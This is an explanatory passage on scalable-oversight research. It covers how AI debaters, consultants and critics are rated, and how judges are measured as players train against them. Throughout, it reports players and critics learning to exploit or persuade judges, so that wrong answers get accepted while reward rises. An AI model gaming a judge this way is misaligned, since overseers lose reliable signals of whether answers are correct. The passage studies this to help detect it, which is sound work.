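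The researchers then used the key to give each debater two further ratings: E_C when it argued for the correct answer and E_I when it argued for the incorrect one. If a debater faces a copy of itself, these ratings predict the judge's accuracy:

P(judge is right) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(E_C − E_I)/400))

The judge's 76% accuracy with strong debaters corresponds to a 200-point rating advantage for the correct side. Greater persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate only if the correct side's rating, E_C, rises faster than the incorrect side's, E_I. If training raised both equally, the debater would beat its earlier versions but the judge would be no more accurate.

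In these debates, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the judge couldn't see the text. On tasks where nothing was hidden, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could not see. The debater's win rate against an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%, or about 260 Elo points. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which was statistically significant but small compared with the debater's improvement. Training a consultant in a similar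 way raised its win rate from 36% to about 50% but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared the training judge's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Across checkpoints, the win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Much of the consultants' apparent progress was therefore specific to the training judge. A developer can make this comparison without labels.

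### Measuring the judge during debate training

The judge in the DeepMind loop sees the same problem as the player, though not the player's private reasoning, so the loop is a better test of a gap in ability than debates about hidden stories. Kenton and colleagues found that without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while the player's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. They consider this stability more important than the two-point improvement in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell which checkpoint was best.

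How fast the judge gets worse may matter more than its starting level. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and let the player reply to its critic, the judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at a similar rate. The player ended up nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply. Two measurements during training could therefore be more informative than one careful measurement before it.

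Testing on new problems doesn't protect against a misleading reward. Players trained with the answer key as the reward scored much better on training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when a judge's verdicts were the reward, and it also grew less than the answer-key difference when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The judge's scores can therefore rise on both training and new problems even while accuracy falls.

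A player's win rate against its critic can also stay flat while both improve, so the researchers matched players from some checkpoints with critics from earlier and later ones. The player seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. This method reveals progress that ordinary self-play hides, but because the same judge decides every game, it can't show whether the progress is in mathematics or persuasion.

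Player accuracy and judge quality can also move in opposite directions. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the player became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. They also note that this player could solve most of the problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Because the two experiments also used different models and problems, we can't tell which feature kept the judge reliable in one but not the other.

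### Does the starting gap predict how fast a judge falls behind?

If a large lead protects a judge, a developer could measure the gap once and estimate how long the judge will last. Wang tested this with two players and eight judges in 12 pairings. Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead was

ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

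where a is the player's accuracy. This is positive when the judge is ahead, the opposite of the usual sign for a capability gap. Wang then tracked how far the judge had been fooled:

h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀)

F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is its value before training. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang chose two comparisons in advance, in each of which the judge with the larger lead had the lower AUC:

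| Comparison | Player and judge | AUC | Judge's lead | Step when h reached 0.3 | Late h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B and Qwen 7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

Both times, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner and more thoroughly. Across all 12 pairings, late h had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead, but that is too few pairings to establish that AUC is the better predictor. Wang's lead may also be a poor measure of the gap, because it subtracts skill at solving from skill at recognising answers.

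The judge's size was also no substitute for testing it. With the same 0.5B player, late h was 0.37 for a Qwen judge, 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge, though all three judges had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than their players, because only one judge was smaller than its player, and it solved the problems about as well as the player did.

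Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looks for early warnings by imitating training instead of running it. The player writes N answers to a question, and the judge ranks them from 1 (worst) to N (best). Picking the best of n random draws, with repeats allowed, selects the answer ranked r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

If a player draws n times at random, with replacement, from 50 answers and submits the one the judge likes best, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being submitted at n = 1 and an 18% chance at n = 10. Increasing n therefore imitates stronger training towards the judge's preferences, and testing on questions with known answers shows whether accuracy also rises. On ten programming problems, the player's win rate rose while its accuracy fell. On a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points.

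Adding a critic removed the problem on the programming tasks, but selecting the critic's most effective arguments made almost no further difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a frozen critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might matter only after the player has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Its method may not imitate that learning strongly enough. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the debaters' answers cost about $500 per question. The method also can't reveal a habit that a player learns on one question and applies to others.

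### Fixed, updated and copied judges

A fixed judge gives the clearest measurements. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on chemistry models, describes its frozen judge as a control variable, because updating the judge would change the target during training. The paper therefore attributes its gains to the player alone. But with a fixed judge, the gap widens whenever the player improves, and eventually the judge may be unable to tell good answers from better ones.

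*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit. One model wrote tasks, a second answered them, and a judge scored the answers. With a frozen judge, the player kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. It finished below a player whose judge was updated each round, by 1.66 points on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points on open-ended tasks. The player with the updated judge was still improving after ten rounds.

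Chu and colleagues trained the updated judge on pairs of answers, assuming in advance which answer in each pair was better. In one kind of pair, they favored the player's answer over the task-writer's. In the other, they favored an answer assembled from smaller steps over one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the first assumption in 87.9% of the initial comparisons and about 66% of later ones. It agreed with the second in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, but in 70% to 80% by the later rounds. Most labels of the second kind therefore seem to have been wrong at first, and training the judge on those labels alone could have made it worse. Chu and colleagues also report that the judge improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of judging.

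Updating the judge can narrow the gap, but it also changes the scoring scale. If a player scores 0.7 with one judge and 0.8 with the next, the player may have improved or the new judge may be more generous. *VeriFine* (2026), on models that reason about physical tasks, addresses this with a fixed test set and a second judge that has human-made reference answers. When progress on the test set stalls and no longer matches the training judge's rewards, the system updates the training judge on the player's newest answers, both good and bad.

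Early results can make a frozen critic look better than it is. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared frozen and updated critics for models that act in simulated environments. On an online shopping task, the player with the frozen critic did well at first, but then its progress slowed and the player with the updated critic overtook it. The paper suggests that the frozen critic's advice no longer fitted the player's mistakes.

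A judge that is an earlier copy of the player starts level with it, and this arrangement worked for Kwan and colleagues. But in the closest case in Wang's experiment, a 1.5B player trained against a judge of the same size and family, and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99% while the player's accuracy fell to 43%. The player had started with 61% accuracy as a solver and the judge with 60.5%. Shared errors may have contributed, but Wang's smaller judge came from a different model family and was fooled just as thoroughly.

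Replacing the judge with a newer copy each round can hide how much the player has changed. Suppose each new player wins 60% of its games against the previous version, a lead of 70 points. After five rounds it leads the original by about 350 points, but its measured gap over the latest judge is still 70. Having the original judge score every checkpoint as well would reveal the cumulative change, but not how much of it was real progress on the task.
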